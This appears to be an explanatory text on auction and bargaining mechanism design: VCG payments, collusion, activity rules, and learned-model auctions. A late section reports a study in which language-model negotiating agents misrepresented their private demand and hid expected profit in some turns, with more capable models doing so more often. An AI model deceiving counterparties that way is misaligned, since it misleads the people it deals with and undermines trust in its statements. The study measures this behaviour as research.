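VCG payments don't protect against groups of bidders who collude or bidders who use false names. Lahaie warns of both when items are not substitutes. Suppose the second bidder enters again under another name and bids 6 for B. The best allocation now appears to give one item to each of three bidders. Without the second bidder, the other two bidders' reported values could total at most 12. They also total 12 in this allocation, so the second bidder pays nothing for A. The invented bidder also pays nothing, and the seller's revenue falls from 6 to zero.

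### Why a series of questions weakens the guarantee

Suppose Ann values a single item at 10 and Ben values it at 7. The auctioneer first asks Ann for her value, then asks Ben, "Would you pay more than 10? If not, how much would you pay?" Under VCG payments, the winner pays the other's stated value. If Ben answers honestly, Ann pays 7, and no lie would get her a better result. But Ben can learn Ann's answer from the question. If he spitefully names a figure one cent below it, Ann pays 9.99 if she tells the truth and 7.99 if she says 8.

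Answering truthfully is therefore no longer a dominant strategy. It is still an ex-post equilibrium, which means that each bidder does best by answering truthfully if all the others do, whatever their values turn out to be. Ann doesn't need to guess Ben's value as long as she trusts him to answer honestly.

### What it takes to compute the payments

Lahaie and Parkes's auction ends when every bidder is satisfied at their own prices, but this doesn't always provide enough information to calculate VCG payments. Suppose the auctioneer charges the second bidder 7 for A and offers the first bidder C for nothing, AB for 5 and all three items for 7. The first bidder likes C best, and the auction could end. But without the second bidder, the first should get all three items, and at these prices they would still choose C.

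Lahaie therefore has the auctioneer continue with universal demand queries. Each bidder must now confirm that, at the same prices, their favourites include both the bundle they would get in the chosen allocation and the bundles they would get if each rival in turn were absent. The first bidder would object that C is better than ABC, and the auctioneer would have to correct the prices. At a price of 6 for all three items, C and ABC would both give the first bidder a utility of 6, so they would accept both.

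The auctioneer can now calculate the payments from the prices alone. Each bidder pays the highest revenue the auctioneer could get from the other bidders alone, minus the others' prices for the bundles they receive in the chosen allocation. The second bidder therefore pays 6 − 0 = 6. With the old price of 7 for ABC, the formula would have charged 7. The correct payments make truthful answers an ex-post equilibrium. Bidders don't have to learn a new type of question, because the auctioneer can split a universal demand query into ordinary ones.

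A simple alternative is to find the best allocation with all the bidders, then again with each one removed. This multiplies the communication by roughly the number of bidders. In *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, Lahaie and Parkes (2008) studied when less communication is enough. If there is only one item, or if there is one unit of each item and every bidder wants only one item, checking the payments takes no more communication than checking the allocation. With several units of each item it can take more, and in some cases no method uses substantially less communication than repeating the whole process for each removed bidder.

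Lahaie gives an example of where the extra work comes from. A seller has five identical items. Ten small bidders want one each, at different values below 9, and a large bidder values every item at 10. A single price of 9 is enough to prove that the large bidder should get all five. But that bidder's payment depends on the five highest values among the small bidders, so checking it takes at least five numbers.

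If the auctioneer only estimates preferences, the guarantee that participants can't gain by lying becomes approximate. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* fits a model of each participant's costs to their answers to preference queries and computes VCG payments from the estimates. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

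### Activity rules

Clock auctions run for many rounds, which tempts bidders to hold back until they have seen what their rivals want. Activity rules prevent this by making early bids limit later ones. Under a points rule, each item is worth a set number of points, and a bidder can never request a bundle with more points than the one they requested in the previous round.

This can block honest answers when items are linked. At prices of 5.50 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, the first bidder in the running example wants only C. If the price of C then rises to 3, the bidder prefers AB, with a utility of 3.50 compared with 3 for C. If each item carries one point, the rule forbids this switch from one point to two.

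Some auctions instead require later bids to be consistent with earlier choices. At the original prices, all three items cost 6.50 more than C, so a bidder who chose C has indicated that A and B add at most 6.50 to it. In the supplementary round, that bidder can bid at most 6.50 more for ABC than for C. Under VCG payments, the second bidder pays the difference between the first bidder's bids for ABC and C. Without the rule, the first bidder could bid 12.90 for ABC, still get C for nothing and raise the rival's payment from 6 to 6.90. The rule limits that payment to 6.50. But it doesn't stop a bidder from answering every round as if they had a different valuation, because such answers never contradict one another.

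### Auctions that use learned models

In auctions where a statistical model picks the questions, the auctioneer stops long before learning everything needed to compute exact VCG payments. Brero and colleagues compute the payments from the values bidders have reported, not from the model's predictions. They also use many of the questions to find out what the remaining bidders could achieve if one bidder were left out. With ten bidders, each bidder answers ten questions in a standard round, one about the best allocation for everyone and nine about allocations that each leave out a different rival.

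They prove that truthful answering is an ex-post equilibrium under two assumptions:

1. If the others are truthful, a bidder's answers don't affect the total the auctioneer finds for the others without that bidder.
2. If everyone is truthful, the auction finds the best allocation.

Under the first assumption, a lie can help a bidder only by raising the total value of the final allocation, but under the second, that total is already as high as possible.

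Neither assumption holds exactly. A bidder's answers influence what the auctioneer asks the others, whose replies can then be used to calculate that bidder's payment. The second assumption fails whenever the auction doesn't find the best allocation, and both this auction and the later MLHCA lost some value in the largest simulated setting.

Brero and colleagues give an example of a profitable lie. One bidder values A at 2, B at 1.10 and the pair at 2, while a rival values each item at 1. The auctioneer first asks the first bidder about B. If the bidder answers honestly, the model's estimate of the bidder's value for A is zero, and the bidder wins B at a price of 1, for a utility of 0.10. If the bidder says 0.90 instead, B appears to be worth more to the rival than to the bidder, so the auctioneer asks the bidder about A. The bidder then wins A at a price of 1, for a utility of 1. The lie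 also raises the total value from 2.10 to 3, because it corrects the model's error about A.

The auction lets bidders volunteer a limited number of values at the start, so that they don't need to tell such lies. The bidder in the example could report that A is worth 2. The auctioneer also mixes up the order of the questions so that bidders can't tell what each one is for. In simulations, the researchers found no form of lying that raised a bidder's utility, but they could test only some of the possible strategies. The proof doesn't cover bidders who collude or who are willing to lose money to harm a rival.

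### Bargaining without an auctioneer

VCG payments rely on an auctioneer who has no private value for the items and can keep the money. Suppose instead that the first bidder already owns A, B and C and considers selling A to the second. Losing A costs the seller 6, and the buyer gains 7. Under VCG, the buyer would pay 6 and the seller would receive 7, so someone else would have to contribute 1.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no general solution. When a buyer and a seller each have a private value, and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile, no set of rules has all four of these properties: trade happens exactly when it creates value, both sides take part voluntarily, no outside money is needed, and truth is an equilibrium. Every familiar rule gives up at least one:

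| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| VCG payments | someone has to cover the shortfall |
| VCG payments, with entry fees to cover the shortfall | a party that expects to gain little stays away |
| Fixed price of 6.50 | no trade if A is worth 6.60 to the seller and 7 to the buyer |
| Price halfway between the two stated values | the seller overstates and the buyer understates |

When parties negotiate several issues, they can also lie about their priorities. Suppose a buyer and a supplier have to settle the delivery speed and a price between 100 and 110. Fast delivery is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the supplier only 1. If both are honest and share the gain equally, the buyer pays an extra 3.50 for fast delivery and each side gains 2.50. If the supplier claims that fast delivery costs 5, splitting the apparent gain equally raises the extra payment to 5.50. The supplier then gains 4.50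 and the buyer 0.50.

An opponent model can make the bluff more convincing. Suppose the supplier makes four offers, all with slow delivery, at prices of 110, 109, 108 and 107. A frequency model that starts with equal weights and adds 0.1 to an issue's weight each time that issue stays the same would give delivery 62% of the total weight. Its true weight is 9%, because the full price range is worth 10 to the supplier and the delivery speed only 1. When the supplier then offers faster delivery, the buyer's agent treats this as a major concession and pays for it.

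Bluffing can also destroy the deal. If the supplier claims a cost of 7, the buyer gives up on fast delivery and the two sides lose a joint gain of 5. Disclosing priorities only after a first deal limits the loss a bluff can cause.

### Language-model agents with private information

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* examined whether language models misrepresent what they know when they have a reason to. A seller who could produce units for 30 each negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who could resell them for 60 each. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. A high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, because a seller who knows how much profit the buyer expects can push for a larger share of it.

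In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 negotiations, each against a copy of itself. They agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because trade was always worthwhile and both sides knew it. But the models took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium.

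Another language model classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in an average of 13.8% of their turns, and low-demand buyers did the reverse in 1.3%. High-demand buyers sent openly false messages about demand in 4.0% of turns, and low-demand buyers in 1.4%. Both types avoided the subject in nearly half of their turns. Agents on both sides hid or understated their expected profit in 14% of turns.

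Agents playing high-demand buyers misrepresented their demand less often when they were impatient. The rate fell from 17.8% when both sides were patient to 9.2% when the buyer was most impatient. Theory predicts the opposite, because a seller can exploit the truth more easily when delay is harmful. Counting both types of buyer, the rate was 11.1% for the most capable models and 4.5% for the weakest, so the stronger models now in use may misrepresent their position more often. Nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand, and the researchers describe the labels for hidden profits as exploratory.

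When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, agreement fell to 96.4% and joint profit to 92.8% of the maximum. The text messages seem to have helped the agents find good contracts, even with some deception.

### Answers in free text

None of these incentive results covers a bidder who describes their wishes in a paragraph and lets a language model turn it into values. The proofs require a clear definition of a truthful answer. A value query has one truthful answer, but an honest bidder can describe the same preferences in many ways, and the model may produce different values from each description.

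Even with VCG payments, a bidder could do better with an exaggerated description than with an accurate one. The payments make it best for a bidder to have their true values entered into the auction, even if an inaccurate description produced them. Huang and colleagues' proxy multiplies the language model's estimates by 0.75 before bidding. If a bidder values AB at 10 and an honest description leads the model to estimate 10, the proxy bids 7.50. If the bidder exaggerates until the estimate reaches 13.33, the proxy bids the true value of 10.

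A proof would have to bound how much a bidder can gain by changing the wording, which requires a reliable account of how the model turns words into values. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* has a statistical model of this kind for preference queries, but free text would need its own. The problem is harder still for mediators that interview both sides and charge no payments, because nothing offsets the advantage of exaggerating.
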